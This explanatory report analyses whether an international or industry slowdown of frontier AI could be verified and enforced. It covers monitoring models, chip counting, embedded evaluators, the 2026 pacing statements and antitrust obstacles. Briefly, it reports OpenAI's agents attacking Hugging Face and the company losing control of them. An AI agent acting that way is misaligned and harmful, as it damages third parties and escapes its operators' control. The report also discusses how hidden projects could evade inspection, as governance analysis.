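1. **The response window.** A follower that breaks the pause at the start needs 12 months to reach the point where the leader stopped. This is twice its original lag because about 81% of its early progress comes from learning what the leader already knows, and less remains to learn as the gap closes. The leader has those 12 months to discover the breach and restart.
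2. **Deterrence.** With Gan's payoffs, the follower complies if the chance of discovery within the window is at least 32%. If monitoring produces m discoveries a month on average, the chance of at least one in w months is 1 − e^(−mw). To reach 32%, m must be at least 0.383/w. With a 12-month window that is 0.032 a month, or one discovery every 31 months.
3. **Consent.** Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 in a race, so it gains 1.5 from the agreement. Monitoring costs each country 27 × m. Neither will pay more than it gains, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.056.
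4. **The critical window.** Both conditions can hold only if w is at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months.

During the pause, both countries keep installing chips, and total computing power doubles every six months. As a result, the later the follower starts to cheat, the faster it catches up, even though the visible gap between the countries has not changed.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of the monitoring needed | Payoff left to each country |
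|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The window falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter a breach in month 24, but the monitoring would leave each country with 0.70, less than the 1.0 it expects from a race. Outsiders took nine months to learn of OpenAI's faster progress, which would already be too slow by the end of the first year.

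Small changes in the assumptions move the date a long way.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

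Matched safety research helps by making a joint pause safer, so each country gains more from the agreement and is willing to pay more for monitoring. With monitoring at half the cost, the test ends at month 31.8 only because a country that began cheating later could not catch up before the 36-month pause expired.

A follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, which is shorter than the critical window from the start. Halving the cost of monitoring shortens the critical window to about 3.4 months, so an agreement between such close rivals could at least begin.

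A greater danger does not always make the agreement last longer. If an immediate race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader's threat to restart is not credible at first, so cooperation can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If unrestrained development is much less dangerous, with a 25% chance of catastrophe, the countries gain too little from a pause to make monitoring worthwhile, and the agreement fails almost at once.

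All of these inputs are illustrative. Gan has no data on what monitoring would cost or how much each government values control, and assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm. The cost of monitoring also leaves out the secrets that inspectors might learn. A mutual race remains an equilibrium even while cooperation can hold, so the dates show only when an agreement could work, and the two countries might still race.

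### A five-year pause

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. They pause development in 2035, when AI is about as good as the top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, both countries declare their computing power, allow training only in data centres that auditors check, and make their research transparent.

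In Gan's original example, cooperation can be sustained for less than a third of those 60 months. If its equations are extended to the full five years, the response window shrinks to about one month by the end. Monitoring would then have to cost roughly a sixth of what Gan assumes, and a government that took more than a month to restart would be too late.

But the window shrinks because the follower's secret project can use more and more chips. Plan A is meant to prevent this by sending every new chip to a licensed and inspected customer. If the hidden stock of chips stopped growing and algorithms did not improve, the window would stop shrinking.

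A small hidden stock of chips could still be useful. In Gan's model, the pace of research rises with the square root of computing power, so a project with 1.5% of the chips works at about 12% of the pace of a project with all of them. Plan A's scenario assumes a smaller secret project, with the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips out of about 200 million worldwide. That is 0.25% of the total, enough for about 5% of the full pace.

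### Better algorithms, fewer chips

Counting chips becomes less useful as developers learn to do more with fewer of them. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

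An H100 performs up to about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. About 32,000 of them could complete such a run in three months, using roughly 45 megawatts, which is not unusual for a commercial data centre. Plan A's hidden project could complete the same run in six days.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, calls Anthropic's figure bad news for most agreements that rely on verifying computing power. A reply to the post points out that the statement covers most of the year's models, so the strongest may have needed more. The final run is also only part of the work. A developer first needs many experiments to find a good method, and Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

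Estimates of the speed of algorithmic progress differ widely. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that reaching a given capability takes about six times less training compute each year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a yearly reduction of 16 to 60 times for developers who are catching up, and cites an older estimate of three times. The table shows how soon a hidden project could train a model as capable as today's frontier models using 1% of the computing power that this takes now.

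| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years until 1% is enough |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 11.4 |
| 3 times | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 2.6 |
| 16 times | 1.7 |
| 60 times | 1.1 |

At any of the published rates, the limit on chips would stop providing protection before a five-year pause ended. The first row uses an invented rate to show how much longer the limit would remain effective if the agreement also slowed research on algorithms.

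Limiting computing power might automatically slow algorithmic progress too. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model algorithmic progress as a result of investment in computing power, so in their model slower investment also slows algorithmic progress. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, adds that many algorithmic improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. A hidden project restricted to small runs might therefore gain less from new algorithms than past rates of progress suggest. But those rates come from years when developers could experiment freely, so nobody knows how much progress would slow during a pause.

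A cap on what companies release or train can also create problems later. Larsen and colleagues warn that if researchers keep finding better algorithms without using them, a company that leaves the agreement or steals the ideas could catch up very quickly. They would limit algorithmic research as well, which again raises the problem of inspecting ideas.

A hidden project could build on capable models whose weights anyone can download. An agreement could stop the release of new weights but could not recall the copies people already have. Developers can also narrow the gap with a stronger model by distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. Inspectors who watch only large training runs would miss much of this.

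### Evaluators inside the companies

People with access to a company's staff and records can see some of what chip counts miss. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic planned to let outside evaluators check these figures, with access comparable to its own risk assessors'. Outside evaluators have worked inside Anthropic since October 2026, and OpenAI announced similar arrangements in November.

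METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an early result that shows both the value and the limits of this approach. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, used confidential evidence about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. It could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on it.

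Like the sensor in the 1987 missile treaty, this arrangement eases the trade-off between transparency and security by giving others a verdict without the details. It works only for rivals that trust the evaluator. American companies might accept METR's word about one another, but the Chinese government has little reason to. Evaluators also cannot inspect a site they do not know about. Even with this much access, the evidence was often ambiguous, so the parties might disagree about whether a real breach had occurred.

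Evaluators can still make other checks more effective. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that parties to an agreement want to keep any cheating secret, so inspectors only have to make cheating unprofitable, not impossible. Three independent checks that each catch 20% of breaches together catch 49%. That is well above the 11% detection rate that deterred the patient developers in the basic repeated game, but just short of the 50% needed when a successful breakout wins the race for good.

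### Structural or merely costly?

Whether a slowdown can be verified and enforced depends on what the agreement limits and how long it has to last. If racing is the dominant strategy, a promise to slow down without outside checks is structurally weak, because more meetings and firmer wording do not make violations more likely to be detected. Violations of a worldwide ban on better algorithms would also be hard to detect with existing tools, because inspectors have no physical object to count.

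Verifying and enforcing a one- or two-year cap on large training runs in the United States and China looks costly but possible. This assumes that both governments admit inspectors, that nearly all chips can be found, that algorithmic progress slows along with large experiments, and that a cheating party would need many months to gain a decisive lead. If a few weeks with a hidden cluster were enough, even frequent inspections would come too late. A five-year cap would probably fail unless monitoring became much cheaper or the agreement also restrained algorithmic research.

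Dasdan's highest grade for enforcement difficulty therefore fits some agreements but is too high for a short cap on training. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, likewise finds workable approaches for some AI activities but severe political barriers to detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons. Harack expects research done now to reduce the costs and security concerns. Amodo, a company that works on verification technology, calls in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* for a government-funded team that would try to defeat proposed systems and publish its results, including the failures. Without such tests, any model's detection probabilities are guesses.

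Political obstacles could block an agreement that is technically enforceable. Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes. This rules out the most intrusive audits, but not necessarily chip counts or limits on the connections between racks. Chatham House also says the United States has no incentive to bind its own industry by treaty. If so, Washington does not expect to gain from restraint, and better inspections would not change that.

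The lack of institutions is a more ordinary problem. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* found in July 2026 that neither the United States nor China had a body with clear authority to evaluate frontier AI. Each government can create one without the other's consent. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its talks with China to prepare verification measures before the two sides agree on any limit.

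## What happened when AI developers tried to slow down together?

The speed of AI development is not limited by any treaty or checked by any inspector. Developers who want the industry to slow down have therefore relied on open letters, company policies and public promises. In 2026 they came closer than ever to a joint slowdown, but by early December no company had accepted a limit on its speed that anyone else could enforce.

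### Promises that depended on rivals

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and they asked governments to impose one if the companies did not act quickly. Thousands of people signed, but no pause followed. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company four months later.

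Dasdan attributes the failure to dominance, since a developer that stopped alone would have fallen behind. Amodei, by contrast, wrote in September 2026 that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to act as agents or to deceive anyone in a significant way. He compared studying them to prevent later dangers to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. If he is right, the condition missing in 2023 was Pareto-inefficiency. Developers would have given up progress and gained little safety, so they had no clear reason to prefer a general pause to a race.

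Companies also promised restraint in certain circumstances in their safety policies, but some of these promises depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and made any delay depend partly on whether it was ahead of its competitors. Such clauses protect a company from being the only one to hold back, which has a payoff of 0 in the developers' game, but they also mean one careless rival can release all the others from their promises.

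At Davos in January 2026, Amodei and Hassabis both said they would prefer a general slowdown. Amodei named enforcement as the obstacle and thought an enforceable agreement with China would be very hard to reach. But he was confident that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he and Hassabis could work something out between their two companies.

In June, Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development, Semafor reported. The company expected to hold back if its closest rivals "also did so in a verifiable manner" (quoted in Lawfare). This position, like the remarks at Davos, fits both an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma. In either game, if every company waits for proof that the others have slowed down, they all keep racing.

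### A petition and a partial halt

On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". That day, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Of the 1,134, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed. The total later reached 1,386.

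The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask any company to slow down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a policy specialist who had talked to many of them and found that they wanted only the ability to pause later. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signatories also said that no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

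The statement is good evidence that many people inside the companies see both dominance and enforcement difficulty in their own situation. It is weaker evidence that their employers would accept a slowdown, because signing it did not commit anyone to hold back.

OpenAI slowed down on its own for a while that summer. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said its agents' attack on Hugging Face had forced the company to pause its model training. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes this as a pause in parts of frontier development. In August, OpenAI said it would slow work on its next model, GPT-6 Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. It released Astra on September 3. Five days later, it announced that a stronger, unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

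A company that slows down alone is an exception to the claim that racing is always the better choice for a developer. But OpenAI had a self-interested reason to stop, since a developer that loses control of its agents endangers its own systems and reputation and risks lawsuits. In Schelling's terms, this danger was an internality, a harm to the chooser, and it can make restraint worthwhile whatever rivals do. The motive lasts only until the company believes it has repaired its security, and it doesn't lead the company to hold back for the sake of others.

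OpenAI alone decided how much to halt and for how long. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the incident might have reached the "critical" level in the company's safety policy. OpenAI had promised to pause development at that level until it had better controls, but it did not confirm that the level had been reached. Rivals have little reason to rely on a promise when the company that made it also judges whether it applies.

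### Nine hours in September

Pressure increased in early September. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic and accused the two companies of gambling with people's lives. On September 12 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he proposed three steps:

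1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

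Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did. That step makes a slowdown easier to verify but does not itself slow development. Amodei also wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. He hoped to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability.

Musk, whose AI company is now part of SpaceX, replied "Dario is right" an hour later. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier, and promised to give outside evaluators access to OpenAI too. Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed working through. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the four biggest laboratories as endorsing a slower pace within nine hours.

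None of these replies named a speed, a starting date or a penalty, so a company could endorse the idea without changing its plans. Such endorsements could still start a slowdown in an assurance game by making each company more confident that the others would slow down too, but they would change nothing in a prisoner's dilemma.

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. He said that if they did not, their statements were a bid for favourable regulation or an election-season stunt. But a refusal would not prove insincerity, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma may sincerely want a common limit and still refuse to be the only one that observes it.

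Amodei also wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's, since otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. A six-month lead, the figure Gan uses for illustration, would not cover the year or two Amodei hopes to gain. American companies could then gain that much time only if China slowed down too, or if export controls lengthened their lead.

### The agreement as an offence

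In the United States, competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and courts have long applied it to rivals who jointly limit what they sell. Amodei wrote in his essay that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some conversations about safety. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

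On September 18, four consumers filed a class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as its acceptance. They rely on public statements and press reports, not internal documents, and do not claim that the companies invented the danger. They argue that the companies have no waiver, no exemption from Congress and no agency order to slow down. They want an injunction and triple damages. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) identifies paid subscribers as the people a slowdown might harm.

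The suit adds to the usual obstacles to enforcement because a court, which could enforce an ordinary contract, might punish the developers for keeping this agreement. Suppose that legal costs take 1 point from each developer in every round in which both hold back. In the developers' game, mutual restraint then yields 2 instead of 3, and the discount factor needed to sustain it rises from 0.5 to 0.75 even if detection is certain. If the costs exceed 2 points, the game is no longer a dilemma, because the developers are better off when both race than when both hold back.

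The law also gives companies a reason to keep agreements vague. They could argue that they never agreed to slow down, and this defence is stronger if they have settled fewer details. An agreement precise enough for evaluators to check would be easier for plaintiffs to prove. Lawfare had warned in March that uncertainty about antitrust law was already discouraging cooperation on safety.

Others see the demand for a waiver as the real danger. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. A slowdown that benefits the companies could indeed hurt their customers.

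### What the White House agreed with the companies

The federal government had already shown that it could slow the companies down. In the months before the July petition, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI delayed the full release of another after officials judged it similarly capable. American developers, unlike states, therefore have an authority above them, just as hockey players had a league that could have required helmets years before it did.

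On September 29, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The companies promised four layers of controls and audits, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", but it creates no legal obligations (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." Anthropic's Amodei called the accord only a start.

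The accord now has deadlines. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These measures could help with enforcement by making the companies' internal conduct easier to observe. But they do not set a common pace, so the companies have the same incentive to race as before.

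The administration's main argument against a slower pace was that China would not slow down. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave this reason in September when he said, "We can't pause." This leaves open what the United States should do if China did slow down. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, so he may not accept that a race is worse than mutual restraint.

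The day after Amodei's essay, Berkowitz observed that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart. The two governments did take one small step together in September, when the White House moved during a Chinese state visit to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the move. A hotline may prevent one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not limit either side's development or allow one to inspect the other.

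### Did anyone slow down?

Developers kept releasing new models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of models, ranked it second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, November 2026). Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max the same month, which Bloomberg presented as an answer to American rivals (*Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*, November 2026).

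Release dates are a poor measure of pacing, however. A model released in November may have been largely trained before September, and a company can slow its internal research while its products continue to improve. Amodei had said in advance that progress would still seem fast. To detect a moderate slowdown, outsiders would need to know how quickly each company's best internal models were improving before and after September 12, and how quickly they would have improved without the attempt to slow down. Embedded evaluators may eventually be able to compare the rates before and after that date. For now, the public evidence rules out a general halt in releases but not a modest slowdown in development.

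In November, Amodei went beyond appeals and proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He said Anthropic had begun to follow these principles voluntarily. His request for a law suggests he does not expect the promises made in September to be enough.

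### Publicity, profit and law

The events of 2026 might have had more to do with politics than with a coordination dilemma. Amodei's essay appeared 52 days before the midterm elections, when members of Congress were demanding action and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. If so, the companies only needed to sound willing to slow down.

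Another explanation is commercial interest. Karpf points out that Anthropic was preparing to go public and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion while its chief executive called for a slower pace. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Musk, who endorsed the essay, sells Anthropic data-centre capacity. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubted whether a leaked draft of Anthropic's preferred bill was better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei had already rejected the charge in August, saying that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that disadvantage frontier companies.

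The dilemma would remain even if the companies' motives were commercial. Members of a cartel all profit from restraint, but each is still tempted to cheat. Leading companies that wanted a slower race only to protect their profits would need verification and penalties just as much as companies that feared a catastrophe.

Antitrust law could also explain much of the record. Companies that feared antitrust suits would speak in general terms, ask the government for protection and avoid setting a joint limit, which is what these companies did. But the law cannot explain everything, because a company may lawfully slow down by itself, and OpenAI needed no waiver for its halt in the summer.

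The companies' later behaviour could help distinguish between these explanations. If they received legal permission and still set no limit, antitrust law would look like an excuse. If one of them kept to a costly limit after public attention had faded, publicity would be a poor explanation.

### Dasdan's predictions so far

Dasdan predicts that voluntary pauses on AI development will fail to start or soon collapse, that safety commitments will erode under competition, and that racing will intensify as AI approaches human performance. The first prediction fits the record. The 2023 letter did not lead to a pause, OpenAI's partial halt did not prevent a major release within weeks, and the September endorsements have not produced a common limit. But this is weak support for a structural explanation, because someone who thought the companies were only seeking publicity would have predicted the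 same.

The record on commitments is mixed. Anthropic weakened its promise to pause in February. OpenAI worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits, according to a New York legislator cited by Axios. But Anthropic had outside evaluators at work about a month after promising them, and OpenAI announced similar arrangements in November. Competition has not eroded these evaluation commitments so far, perhaps because they barely slow development.

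OpenAI's pretraining began to improve much faster in February, and Amodei says progress across the industry has accelerated since the summer. He attributes the acceleration mainly to AI's growing ability to build its own successors. Development can therefore speed up without more rivalry, so faster progress alone does not confirm the third prediction.

Dasdan would count it as evidence against the analysis if the major developers took part in a voluntary, verifiable pause of at least twelve months. Amodei's essay came out only 84 days before December 5, 2026, and even a pause that began the day it came out could not meet this test before September 12, 2027. None of the companies has announced a pause, so the twelve months have not started, but it is too early to say that pacing has failed.

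Pacing might also succeed without counting against Dasdan's theory. Amodei proposes slower progress, which Dasdan might not accept as a pause. If evaluators, audits and a new law brought about the slowdown, Dasdan could treat it as consistent with the theory, because information and institutions would have changed. Only a slowdown that the companies sustained without such changes would clearly count against the theory, and Amodei's plan is designed to bring those changes about.

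## Which changes could make restraint hold?

Amodei's plan would change what rivals can see and what the law requires. Other proposals would reduce the number of competitors, shrink the reward for racing, increase the punishment for a breach or change what developers expect of one another. In the repeated developers' game, all of them bear on one inequality, which compares the gain from racing alone with the loss that may follow:

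T − R ≤ ψ × (R − P) × δ/(1 − δ)

A remedy that makes T smaller than R does more, because restraint is then the best response to restraint even in a single round.

### Fewer competitors

Rivals that merged their projects would have nobody to race. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models several labs as AI advances from automating programming to surpassing human scientists. One more month of delay reduces the total hazard by V, but it also postpones the labs' rewards, which they discount at a monthly rate r. A rule that slowed all N labs together would therefore favour another month whenever V is at least r. A lab deciding alone counts only its own share, 1/N, of the hazard that its speed adds, and delay also makes it less likely to win the commercial prize. It accepts another month only if

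V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's chance of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to earn.

| | V needed for another month of delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Four labs racing | 10.6% | 95% | 81% |
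| Three labs under one rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

Gan assumed the second row, so only the differences between rows are results. The model also ignores what customers would lose from a delay, which helps explain why the common rule is so strict. If each new lab adds its own hazard instead of sharing a fixed total, labs may do less research as their number grows, but the total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

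Advocates of a joint project often compare it to CERN, the European physics laboratory, where states pooled money for equipment. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) finds the comparison seriously flawed and considers a project between the United States and China neither feasible nor desirable. It calls the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies, a better model. An allied project would reduce the number of competitors but leave the rivalry with China in place.

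A single worldwide project would end that rivalry too, but whoever controlled it might hold more power than any government has ever had. Dasdan warns that such a project could lead to totalitarian control and might be worse than the race.

### A smaller reward for winning

Under a windfall clause, developers promise in advance to give away much of any extraordinary profit from AI. The version Dasdan discusses covers profits above 1% of world economic output. Suppose a developer that races alone in the original game must give half of its 5 points to charity. If both race, neither gains a lead, so neither owes anything.

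| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2.5 |
| **A races** | 2.5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The pledge has turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. A developer that trusts its rival to hold back now gets 3 by holding back too and 2.5 by racing. But a developer that expects its rival to race still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so mutual racing remains an equilibrium. Each developer holds back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will. Even if a lone winner had to give away everything, each would still need to be more than 25% sure.

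Paying the 2.5 points to the rival instead of to charity would remove the need for trust. Holding back alone would then yield 2.5, more than the 1 from mutual racing, and restraint would be dominant. But governments may find it much harder to promise money to a rival than to charity.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* extends Armstrong's race model by letting firms pledge to give away a share w of the prize if they win. In the model, enmity measures how much a firm minds losing. If two firms know each other's capability, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, up to full safety. The pledge reduces enmity because the loser no longer sees its rival keep the whole prize. If firms consider a donation c times as bad as a disaster, the pledge multiplies enmity by (1 − w)/(1 − cw).

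The table assumes an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.25 and a c of 0.4.

| Share of the prize pledged | Leader's safety level | Leader's expected payoff | Rival's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 80% | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 62.5% | 100% | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The leader pledges to give away most of its prize and still gains, because it no longer has to take risks to stay ahead. The best pledge for the leader is the smallest one that brings full safety. Firms gain more from a pledge when the race is more dangerous. A leader that could be fully safe without a pledge would only lose money by making one.

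The winner might refuse to pay, and the paper notes that a firm with such powerful AI might be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it. Dasdan adds that the winner would keep its military and political supremacy even after sharing profits, so the clause suits companies better than governments.

### Making racers pay for the danger

Shared danger does not deter a country that expects its rival to launch anyway. In the earlier example, where a launch carries a 20% chance of a disaster in which each country loses 100, going first is worth −10 and going second −20. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* proposes a liability that falls only on the country that launches. If that country had to pay a further L after a disaster, going first would be worth −10 − 0.2L, which is worse than going second when L exceeds 50.

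The paper recommends a liability of twice one country's loss, or 200 here. A country would then launch first only if it stood to gain at least 40, the two countries' combined expected loss. Since nobody could collect after a global catastrophe, the launcher would have to deposit the money beforehand.

The paper concedes that no company or state could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, and it considers the scheme most useful for disasters that people survive. But under the proposal, anyone who launches without an independent safety certificate also loses the deposit, whether or not a disaster follows. The certain loss of a deposit of 40 deters a launcher as much as a 20% chance of owing 200. The paper's formula treats the deposit as lost only after a failure, so it overstates how large the deposit must be.

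The larger difficulty is finding someone to hold the deposits and issue the certificates. A government can do both for companies under its control, but no authority can do so for the United States and China. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a voluntary fund to avoid the need for coercion. The fund would collect part of the gains from the race and use it to speed up safety research, but a developer that expected to win would have the least reason to join.

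### Sharing technology with the follower

A leader can also make restraint more attractive to a follower by sharing what it discovers. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022, preliminary draft) models a race towards a decisive form of AI, with many smaller discoveries along the way. Under the pact in the model, the follower stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the pact, both race.

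The leader and the follower must both prefer the pact to a race. A follower that is very close would rather compete because it has a good chance of winning, and a leader that is very far ahead would rather keep its discoveries because it has little to fear. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the pact works when the follower is two discoveries behind. If the gap is one, the follower defects, and if it is three or more, the leader does.

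Higher stakes can help the pact hold. If losing the race is only a quarter as bad in that example, the pact fails however large or small the gap between leader and follower, because the leader no longer fears a race enough to share anything. When the smaller discoveries are worth little, a large gap is no obstacle, since a follower that is far enough behind gives up or accepts a deal.

Paying the follower in cash can fail where sharing works. While the follower does no research, the gap widens until the leader can stop paying without fear of a race. The follower foresees this and starts racing before that point, so the leader has no reason to begin paying. Sharing keeps the follower close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a lasting reason to keep the agreement.

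Stafford and Trager compare the pact to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The first American and Soviet draft only banned the spread of nuclear weapons. States without nuclear weapons objected, and the final text promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. The treaty also illustrates the pact's main danger, since some studies find that states which receive civilian nuclear help become more likely to seek weapons. Harmless and dangerous research overlap even more in AI, so a leader may have little to offer that would not also help its rival race.

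Gan considers an extreme form of sharing, in which every lab publishes all its findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and each lab's research moves everyone closer to danger, so the labs slow to the pace the common rule would set. Delayed publication or some private research would restore part of the motive to race, and labs abroad could use the published findings without sharing their own.

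### A punishment worse than a race

A return to racing is a weak threat if one breakout can win the race for good. In the earlier version of the game, a very patient developer holds back only if the chance of timely detection is at least 50%. If the rival could respond by disabling the developer's project, cutting the developer's payoff to −1 per round instead of 1, a 33% chance would be enough.

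Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend a threat of this kind between states. Hendrycks had proposed it earlier that year with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to sabotage any rival project that seems to threaten their survival, and they want to turn that tendency into stable deterrence, with agreed ways for states to communicate and observe each other's projects.

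MIRI's *Refining MAIM* doubts that such a threat would be stable. It objects that the states have no clear line both could monitor, and that sabotage may not stop a project. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that a rival's progress is harder to watch than the proposal suggests.

Unreliable sabotage may be worse than none. An attack might work only half the time. If the attacker can still restart its own programme after a failure, the chance of detection must then be at least 40% for restraint to hold. If a failed attack uses up the time in which the attacker could have caught up, the chance of detection must be at least 67%, which is more than the threat of a race alone would require.

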